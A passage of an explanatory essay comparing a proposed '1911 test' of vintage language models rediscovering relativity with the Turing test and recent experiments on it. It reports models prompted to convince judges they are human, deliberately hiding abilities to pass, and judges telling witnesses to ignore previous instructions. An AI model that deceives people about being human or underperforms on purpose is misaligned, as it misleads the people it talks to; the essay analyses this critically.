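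An experiment based on an older revolution, the Copernican one, shows how easily such sentences appear. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model of only 110 million parameters that learned from about 30 million tokens of text that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but it produced more of them before its extra training on geocentric astronomy than after. The statements seem to have come from recombining words about the Earth, the Sun and motion, not from finding a fault in the old astronomy. The paper does not claim that the model reasoned towards a Sun-centred system, and it suggests that a model this small can't keep an explanation consistent over several sentences.

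### The other vintage models

Three other projects are larger than GPT-1900. A team of economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913. The largest is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text up to the end of 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

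| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Cutoff | Training operations | Relativity still unknown at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | special and general |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946 | about 2 × 10²¹ | general, for the 1913 model |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | about 6 × 10²¹ | general |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | about 2 × 10²² | neither |

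(The last three figures for training come from a standard estimate, six operations for each parameter and each token read. TypewriterLM read its collection about 2.6 times.)

The most capable of these models can't be used for either relativity test, because general relativity was already fifteen years old and famous by 1930. Levine and colleagues chose the 1930 cutoff because works up to the end of that year are out of copyright in the United States. They mention Hassabis's question as an example of what one could ask such models, but don't report trying it. Talkie could be given a different Einstein test. The targets Levine and colleagues suggest include Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography.

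In a related test, Levine and colleagues showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best result, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. It is a real but very small example of a model doing something nobody had written about before its cutoff. Levine and colleagues also found that vintage models get slowly but steadily better at such programming tasks as they get larger.

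TypewriterLM has a suitable cutoff date, and Luo and colleagues name the Einstein test as a use that would need a model like theirs. They tested it on school science, common sense and historical events, but not on gravity. Its training text would put it at a serious disadvantage. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of the text, while scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The text is also in English, whereas Einstein published his papers of 1905, 1907 and 1911 in German, and the 1901 treatise from which he and Grossmann took much of their mathematics is in French. All of these works appeared before the 1913 cutoff, but the training text probably includes none of them.

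### Too little text and too little computing

A frontier model takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, some 900,000 times as many as GPT-1900 took. If the frontier run lasted a hundred days, the same machines could train GPT-1900 in about ten seconds and Talkie in about six minutes.

A rich company could buy enough computing power to close this gap, but there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. By a common rule of thumb, training is most efficient with about twenty tokens per parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training a frontier model takes well over a thousand times as many operations. Repeating the same text makes it possible to train a bigger model, as Luo and colleagues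 did, but each repetition helps less. The trillion-token estimate also covers everything up to 1930, and a cutoff of 1911 would remove two decades of heavy printing.

Text in other languages would help, and it matters more for this test than its volume suggests. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a project that trains models from scratch on Polish text from before 1918 and has collected 3.1 billion words. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a project at Oxford's library to train open models on heritage collections. Levine and colleagues call adding more languages a high priority. They also hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. When *Chronologic* (2026) compared how well models represent the past that September, it still used the 13-billion-parameter Talkie.

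Some of the apparent weakness of vintage models comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. They kept the scenes that would have made sense before 1800 and had a modern model rewrite them in old-fashioned prose, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". With these changes, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie scored 52%, almost matching Qwen3-4B, though Qwen3-4B is a small model, far below the frontier. Vintage models may therefore understand more than their scores on modern tests suggest, and a fair Einstein test would need questions written in the language of the time.

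### What scanning does to physics

Everything from 1911 was on paper, so a developer needs software to turn pictures of pages into text. Older programs make many mistakes. In Talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "the people" came out as "^he people", and much of the page is worse. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

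Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts. A scanner trained on modern physics could in principle replace a smudged formula with the one Einstein published later. The team is therefore building its own scanning system for old documents.

Scanning errors do more harm to physics texts than to fiction. A reader can usually guess a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, but a lost exponent or index changes an equation's meaning. Cleaning the text can also remove mathematics. Luo and colleagues discard fragments that contain many capital letters or symbols because these are scanning errors in most books, but in a treatise on geometry they are often part of the mathematics. Any team that wanted to run the 1911 test would probably have to transcribe the important papers by hand, which is feasible for a few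 thousand pages but not for a whole library. It would also have to select those pages without being influenced by its knowledge of the answer.

### How the future gets in

A book may contain text written after its listed publication date. A library may hold an 1850 text in a 1950 edition with a new foreword, and an editor's footnote can mention later events. Catalogues also contain plain errors. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for telltale word sequences and removes suspect documents, but enough got past it that when they asked Talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

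Luo and colleagues traced leaks in TypewriterLM to the dates in their largest collection. The collection dates each book by its year of printing, but it may date a journal or other series by the year the series began, so volumes from decades later can pass the filter. This is how TypewriterLM came to give information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The problem is especially serious for the 1911 test because it affects scientific journals. *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* began in 1827, and in 1916 and 1917 it printed Willem de Sitter's account of general relativity for English-speaking astronomers. A filter that used the journal's starting date would let that account through.

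To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues used 1,744 questions about events from 1700 to 2025. Talkie gave correct information about 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM did so for 0.6%. These low rates are hard to interpret because a model with poor recall will show less leakage than its training data contains, and these models recall little even of their own period. TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct account for only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, GPT-1900 for 5.6%, and Talkie for 34.5%.

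Their second check doesn't require recall. It adds up the training penalty described earlier, −log *p*, over the description of an event and divides by the length of the text. If events after the cutoff are new to a model, this figure should be higher for them, because their descriptions are less predictable. It was higher for the vintage models, but for Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, it stayed roughly flat across the centuries. Averages over hundreds of events can show that a cutoff is broadly real, but they can't rule out a stray footnote about bent starlight, and one clear paragraph might be enough to spoil the experiment. Leaks are also likely to get worse as models grow, because a larger model needs more text, which people can check less carefully, and memorizes more of it.

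### Teaching an old model to answer

GPT-1900's instruction data came from a modern model with no strict limit on its wording. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by making question-and-answer pairs from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This was not enough to make Talkie a good conversation partner, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, score its answers. The average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. They admit that using Claude shapes Talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to its period, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

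TypewriterLM has the strictest rule. Every word in an example answer must occur in the old passage it is based on, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". A program rejects answers that break the rule, so no answer can contain "spacetime" unless its source does. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed the questions. Luo and colleagues then used these examples to train their own vintage model to write questions for nearly 288,000 more.

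This strictness doesn't seem to make the model much less useful for everyday questions. A judge preferred the better version of TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's on 46.5% of 376 prompts that an old model could reasonably handle. But training on answers made from the words of one old passage mostly teaches a model to restate what it has read, and the 1911 test requires long chains of reasoning. Today's strongest models learn to reason this way largely from rewards for correct solutions. A team could give a vintage model problems from old examination papers and reward it when a program finds that its numbers are correct, which wouldn't require a judge who knows later physics. I think this is the most promising way around the problem, but it works only for questions whose answers people already knew in 1911.

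### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be far easier than training one only on earlier text, but it wouldn't remove what the model has learned about relativity. That knowledge is spread through billions of parameters, which the instruction doesn't change. They would still affect everything the model writes, including which questions it raises and which ideas it drops.

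Modern models can convincingly imitate people from the past. In *Chronologic*'s comparison, Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, missed the intended date by 6.6 years on average, while the conversational version of Talkie missed it by 12.6. Kimi K3 also scored 94% on knowledge of the past, compared with 23% for Talkie. A model that can imitate a physicist of 1911 this well may produce a moving account of how it came to doubt Newton, and nobody could tell whether it had made a discovery or was only playing the part.

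In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead tried to disguise the question. They rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms and asked a model to reconstruct the solution. The method is cheap and can be used with the strongest models available, but it works only if the model doesn't recognise the puzzle and so has to solve it.

Renaming the quantities in a problem does not disguise relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterprets the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names in place and 48% of the time, about chance, when the experimenters renamed every quantity. Relativity was the exception, at 100% under every condition, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever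 its variables are called.

Two of the same experiment's five cases were invented, so there was no history to remember, yet accuracy still fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Names evidently convey meaning as well as triggering recall, so a model that fails a disguised puzzle may be missing information that any physicist would need. The numbers are rough, with only twelve trials for each case, but they are evidence against treating a disguised problem as a substitute for real ignorance.

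### Could a language model do it at all?

If Zahavy is right that language models can't invent the premises of a new theory, all this engineering is pointless. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts they can choose among existing explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease. But he thinks they can't invent a cause for which language has no template yet.

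His reason is that AI systems learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce.

This argument confuses two kinds of error. Training reduces a language model's errors in predicting the next word, not the positions of planets, so the model still has something to learn even though Newton's law is accurate. Einstein also replaced that law mainly because it conflicted with special relativity, not because of a bad prediction, and finding a contradiction takes deduction, which Zahavy accepts that machines can do. His argument is stronger for the next step, deciding which of two successful theories to give up, because logic alone can't settle that.

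The writing of the time also offered more templates than he suggests. Ernst Mach attacked Newton's absolute space in 1883, and in 1898 Poincaré published an essay asking what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. A vintage model could have read both, but so could physicists across Europe, and Poincaré himself never gave up the ether. Ian Leslie, writing about Zahavy's paper in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, points to deep convictions that steer scientists towards explanations they can't see in the data, such as Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole. Old books are full of such convictions, many of them wrong, and a model that learns to reproduce them all has no obvious reason to commit to one.

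GPT-1900 can't settle this, because a model that weak would fail whether Zahavy is right or wrong. A useful experiment would first give a vintage model Einstein's two assumptions of 1905 and ask what follows, then leave them out and see whether the model proposes them itself. If it could work out from the assumptions that moving clocks run slow, but never proposed them, that would be evidence for Zahavy's view. No existing vintage model seems likely to manage the first step.

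Modern models probably would, and physicists' doubts about them have shifted accordingly. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* covers a 2026 preprint in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he thinks interesting physics starts with something confusing that someone has to turn into a problem, and says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from beginning to end. The physicist Suvrat Raju, quoted by Sky News Arabia, says current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth asking. Unlike Zahavy, neither Sous nor Raju claims that the obstacle is inherent in this kind of system.

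Some researchers are already using these models on open questions about gravity. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Chandrasekaran claims to get finite answers where calculations usually give infinities, and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the work, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Contamination is not a concern because nobody already had the answer, but this also means that nobody can yet mark the result.

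## How does the Turing test work, and have machines passed it?

The Turing test is much cheaper to run than the 1911 test, and researchers have run it many times. A trial needs a machine, some volunteers and a chat program, and the volunteers' verdicts determine the result. At least three language models have passed the version closest to the usual reading of Turing's proposal. The significance of those passes depends partly on details that Turing never specified.

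### The game Turing described

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He argues that if the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it. He considers this absurd, so he replaces the question with one about a game.

A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. If asked about the length of his hair, the man might say it is shingled and the longest strands are about nine inches. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before.

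This makes the original standard a comparison. If the man fools the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to fool the interrogator in about 30 as well. Later in the paper, though, Turing has the machine play against a man and does not mention the woman. Most people since have understood the game as one machine against one person, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human.

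Because the conversation is typed, the machine's body and voice don affect the result. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he wanted the interrogator to be free to ask about almost anything people do. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. In his imagined exchange, the reply to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing didn't comment on the error, but such a mistake would help a machine pass as human.

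Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought that by then educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### Did he mean it as a definition?

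The five minutes and the average interrogator appear only in Turing's forecast. He did not fix the length of a proper test, the number of games, or the skill of the judges. Organisers of later contests often inverted his 70% figure, treating fooling 30% of judges as a pass. *Who are you?* (2026) objects that the figure comes from a prediction about the year 2000 and has nothing to do with the criterion. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who have run the best-known recent trials, also consider the 30% mark arbitrary.

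Turing's paper contains good evidence for reading the game as an operational definition, much like Bridgman's treatment of simultaneity. Turing says he is replacing one question with another, refers to "our criterion for 'thinking'", and calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

The other reading is that Turing claimed only that passing would be strong evidence of thought. He considers the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from people that it fails the game, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. If he had defined thinking as passing, he could have replied that a machine that fails is not thinking.

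In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, unpublished until 1999, Turing said that his question was not the same as whether machines think, but was close enough for the purpose. He also wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. I think the second reading is better, and it makes the test at most a sufficient condition.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was the first program to make people worry that human judges could be unreliable. It used simple rules to turn a person's statements into a therapist's questions, yet some users believed it understood them. Researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

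The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, ran from 1991 to 2019. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) recount the main complaints about it, which were that untrained judges decided quickly and that programs with prewritten replies succeeded more through gimmicks than through understanding.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a Royal Society event in London that it was human (*Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, 2025), and its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test. The program played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with imperfect English, so judges could excuse odd or ignorant answers. It cleared the 30% mark, but two out of three judges identified it as a machine.

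### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen began with a simpler game in which a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges decided that GPT-4 with its best prompt was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges had five-minute conversations and decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

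They then ran the three-party version and released the first results in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer trial. The first two studies involved 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so they would not arrive suspiciously fast. The judge then had to say which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

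Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules, some recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as what courses the students could take. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 (from OpenAI) and Llama 3.1 405B (from Meta) a *persona* prompt, with instructions to act like a fairly introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

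| System | Persona prompt | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, though the model itself was unchanged. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Some judges who chose ELIZA said an AI would not be so rude, so it helped that ELIZA didn't behave like a modern assistant.

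Which machines in the table passed also depends on the pass mark. If a machine has to win 30% of games, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed overall even without the persona, and ELIZA came close with the Prolific judges. If it has to win 50%, only the two persona versions passed. Llama's result with the students is the least certain. They picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly different from half, but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Students who could identify the machine in 60% of games could easily have produced the same result.

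### What 50% and 73% mean

Suppose a judge plays 100 three-party games, and the software places the machine on the left or the right at random. If nothing in the conversations helps her tell the witnesses apart, she will pick the machine as the human about 50 times, whether she tosses a coin or says "left" every time. A rate well below 50% means that judges can identify the machine, as they did in 77% of the games against ELIZA.

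A 50% benchmark doesn't work when the judge sees only one witness, because a judge who called everyone human would give the machine a score of 100%. The proper benchmark in that case is how often judges call real people human. In 2024, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which was 13 points below the rate for people, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

Judges took the GPT-4.5 persona for the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Random guessing would give about 127, with a typical deviation of 8. The judges therefore noticed a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so in the strict sense the machine was distinguishable from a person.

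Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never exceed 50% and that a higher rate indicates a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen point out that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, and that a machine might seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poetry. On their account, judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and the persona matched that idea better than the actual people did. This seems right, but it means that the 73% depends on the judges as much as on the machine, and would probably fall if they learned what to look for. The experiment gave them no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn that the slangy introvert was usually the machine.

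Even if judges were right exactly 50% of the time on average, some of them could still usually tell the machine from the human. For example, half the judges might be right 80% of the time and the other half 20%.

### Longer games, another language and stricter rules

Each witness in the main experiment sent only about four messages in five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated it with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of fifteen minutes. This raised the median to 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over chance was only marginally significant, but the extra time clearly did not let judges reliably identify either model as the machine.

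Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, where everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games with no time limit, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This met their preregistered criterion that accuracy not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, however, judges who are normally right twice as often as they are wrong could have produced a result like this by bad luck.

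The Finnish trial is more informative about prompting. Bergen suggested, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the participants' description of the game and had it write its own instructions. They added only a rule about matching the length of the human's answers. At least for this newer model, a researcher did not have to write the persona.

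Judges in Finland were also misled by language, the clue they trusted most. When they relied on it, especially on colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about known weaknesses of language models, but they did this much less often.

Stricter conditions can help judges identify the machine. Rahimov and colleagues compared a two-minute chat with a single witness, which was always a machine, with a five-minute game in which judges saw a machine and a person side by side. In the longer game, the judge and the human witness both earned a bonus if the judge was right, and a quiz screened out people who had not read the instructions. With a persona prompt, the share of correct verdicts rose from 44% (18 of 41) to 71% (22 of 31). Without one, it rose from 68% (28 of 41) to 93% (27 of 29). Several conditions changed at once, so it isn't clear which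 of them mattered. The experiment also used Llama 3.2 1B, a model about four hundred times smaller than the Llama in the San Diego experiment, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same judges would have caught GPT-4.5. In another trial that Rahimov and colleagues cite, judges had no time limit and identified the older GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time.

A group version of the test removes the fixed roles. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held timed discussions in mixed groups, and everyone, including the models, judged everyone else. People sometimes mistook models for humans in this version too.

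The important missing variation is a test with skilled judges, such as experts in AI or psychology, which Jones and Bergen leave to future work. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) sensibly suggests using one round to find the best judges and a second in which the machines face only them. This design would also distinguish between the two explanations of a 50% average. Turing wanted ordinary judges, but a machine that fools experts for hours would be more impressive than one that fools students for five minutes. Some forecasting questions specify a two-hour version for this reason.

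### Block's machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence of its own. A typed conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways. Programmers would list every sensible opening message a judge could send and write a good reply to each. They would then do the same for everything the judge might say next, and continue until the conversations reached the test's time limit. At each turn, the machine would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply. It would talk as well as its programmers, who would have done all the thinking in advance.

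Nobody could build a table with a stored reply for every possible conversation. If a judge had a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, a fifteen-minute game with eleven messages from the judge would need about 10⁶⁶ stored replies, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. A real machine that passes must therefore produce its answers some other way. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has proposed adding a limit on the machine's size to the test to rule out such tables. Llama 3.1 405B fits on a few disks, so it can't be using one.

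This reply works if the test is meant as evidence of intelligence, but not if it is meant as a definition. Block needed only one possible machine that passes without being intelligent to show that behaving intelligently in conversation and being intelligent are different things. Turing can't easily object that the machine is impractical, because he asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well. But if he offered the game as evidence, he can accept Block's point and keep most of his argument.

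### French's questions about cereal and seagulls

The psychologist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard. A judge could ask witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would give it a low rating without being able to explain why, because the name sets off faint associations they have picked up over a lifetime. A judge who had surveyed people beforehand could compare each witness's ratings with the human average. French called such questions *subcognitive* and thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could answer enough of them correctly.

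Any intelligence with a different history would fail the test despite being intelligent. French compared the test to one devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who decide that a thing can fly only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Bats and helicopters would fail that test even though they fly.

One could ban surveys, but it is hard to ban every question that depends on unconscious associations. It is easier to concede, as Turing did, that failing the test proves nothing. French didn't foresee how many of those associations a machine could learn from text. In San Diego, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, and in Finland, questions about the judge's and witness's physical surroundings gave no advantage. But no judge in either experiment came with survey data, so French's method wasn't tested. Segersven and Henttonen also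 mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Some questions expose a machine because it makes mistakes that few people would. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that leading models in 2025 still miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The most accurate judges in San Diego typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Judges can tell from a failure on such questions that the witness is a machine, but they learn much less about how intelligent it is.

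### Does the test reward lying?

A machine can pass the Turing test only by making someone believe, falsely, that it is human. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models", according to UC San Diego. The machine also has to hide abilities, because a system that answered every question correctly and immediately would do badly. In the San Diego experiment, one of the most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something.

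Defenders reply that deceiving an alert judge takes intelligence, since the machine must anticipate what the judge expects. Jones and Bergen add that simple tricks alone can't explain a pass in the three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than about half the real people it faces. That argument would be more convincing if judges had tested knowledge or reasoning more often. Only 12% of games included such questions, while 61% included small talk, and judges most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdict.

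The persona prompt is the stronger evidence for the objection. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without it, yet judges chose the model as the human in 73% of games with the prompt and 36% without it. If the test measured intelligence, a change of style should not have mattered so much. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of intelligence. Bergen himself now says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

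### Ng's Turing-AGI test

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI test" that keeps the judge from Turing's test but drops the deception. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a New Year letter to his readers, Ng (2026) complains that programs in the Loebner Prize had to imitate typing errors to fool judges, although the main aim of AI development is useful work.

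The subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and programs such as a web browser and Zoom, much like a remote employee without a webcam. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

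The secrecy is meant to stop companies from tuning their models to a published set of questions. Ng also likes that the judge can look for weaknesses anywhere, as Turing's interrogator can. Several days of training and feedback would show whether a system can learn a job, which a five-minute chat does not show. A machine would also gain nothing by pretending not to know things or making deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

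Ng does not say how many jobs a system must do, or who decides whether its work is as good as a professional's. These gaps matter because he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that ran a call centre as well as a professional would meet his pass condition for that job but might be bad at bookkeeping. To support a claim of generality, different judges would have to set many unrelated jobs, and someone would have to decide how many failures to allow. Human professionals would fail most of those jobs too, since few call-centre operators could do a tax lawyer's work after a few days of training.

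Ng thinks every system might well fail in a competition, and says this would be good. He thinks companies that promise AGI within a few quarters do so by lowering the standard for it, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to fund. A public failure would correct those expectations, and a pass would at least mean that someone had built a very valuable AI worker.

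## What would a pass or a failure show, compared with the Turing test?

The 1911 test tends to err by failing those who have general intelligence, and the Turing test by passing systems that lack it. Nearly everyone would fail the 1911 test, including people whose general intelligence nobody doubts. Most people can pass for human in a typed chat, but so can some language models. The table compares the two tests, using the ACM protocol for details that Hassabis left open.

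| | 1911 test | Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether a system can produce one great theory from older knowledge | Whether a system can seem human in typed conversation |
| Who judges | A committee of experts in physics, the history of science and AI | Ordinary people |
| How many people would pass | Almost none | Most (judges accepted about two-thirds of real people in one-witness games) |
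| Is the answer known beforehand? | Yes, to the judges and to everyone who builds the system | There is no set answer |
| How contamination enters | Later text in the training data, hints in the guidance, modern graders | Prompts tuned to what judges expect of a human |
| Cost | A large training run for each cutoff date, plus historians | Volunteers' pay and a chat program |
| Can it be repeated? | With difficulty, because developers know the target after the first use | Easily, with new judges |

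*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey, lists properties that a good test should have. The 1911 test is fairly objective, because a committee can compare equations instead of relying on impressions. According to the survey, a test should also cover everything from low intelligence to superintelligence. The 1911 test does badly here, because a housefly, a clever child and a good professor of physics would all fail it. The Turing test doesn't measure the top of that range, since a machine gains nothing by being cleverer than a person.

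### What a failure would show

About 1.7 billion people were alive in 1911, and one of them arrived at general relativity. Most had never studied physics, but Gunnar Nordström, Max Abraham and Gustav Mie all worked on relativistic theories of gravity in the years before 1915, and none of them found Einstein's. These three physicists would have failed the test, so failing it cannot show that a system lacks human-level intelligence.

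Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a failure rules nothing out, but they still expect some of the systems that will become superintelligent to pass. They argue that people become expert in a field after reading relatively little, so the brain's design must matter more than the amount of text it takes in. A machine with an equally good design should then be able to pass with the books available in 1911. This is a reason to think some machine could pass, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a particular failure, which might come from a poor design, badly scanned journals or bad luck.

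A control experiment would help explain a failure. Testers could train the same design on text up to 1925, when books on general relativity were widely available, and ask the new model to calculate the bending of starlight. If it could not use the theory even after reading about it, the pre-1911 model's failure to invent the theory would be very little evidence about the design's capacity for invention.

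### Is it a test of superintelligence?

According to NewsNowGR, Elon Musk argues that a pass would show superintelligence because Einstein was the great exception among human beings. Some common usage supports him. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* counts a conscious system with the intelligence of an "average, unremarkable human being" as AGI.

Hassabis defines AGI as having every cognitive ability that humans have. By that definition, AGI includes the abilities of the best humans, one of which is devising general relativity. Superintelligence usually means being well beyond the best humans, and matching Einstein once would not meet that standard. Even Benrimoh and colleagues, who first linked their procedure to superintelligence, treat a pass only as a strong sign that superintelligence is possible, because the system would have equalled the greatest human achievements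 without exceeding them.

This reply is consistent, but it sets a standard for AGI that no person meets. Einstein, for example, could not compose like Bach. A system that fully met Hassabis's definition would outdo every individual who has ever lived, and it seems reasonable to call that superintelligence. Musk is comparing the machine with a person, while Hassabis is comparing it with the species. The test is much too hard to be a necessary condition for AGI by Musk's standard, but Hassabis's standard requires passing it along with a very long list of other feats, such as composing like Bach.

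### A narrow system that passes

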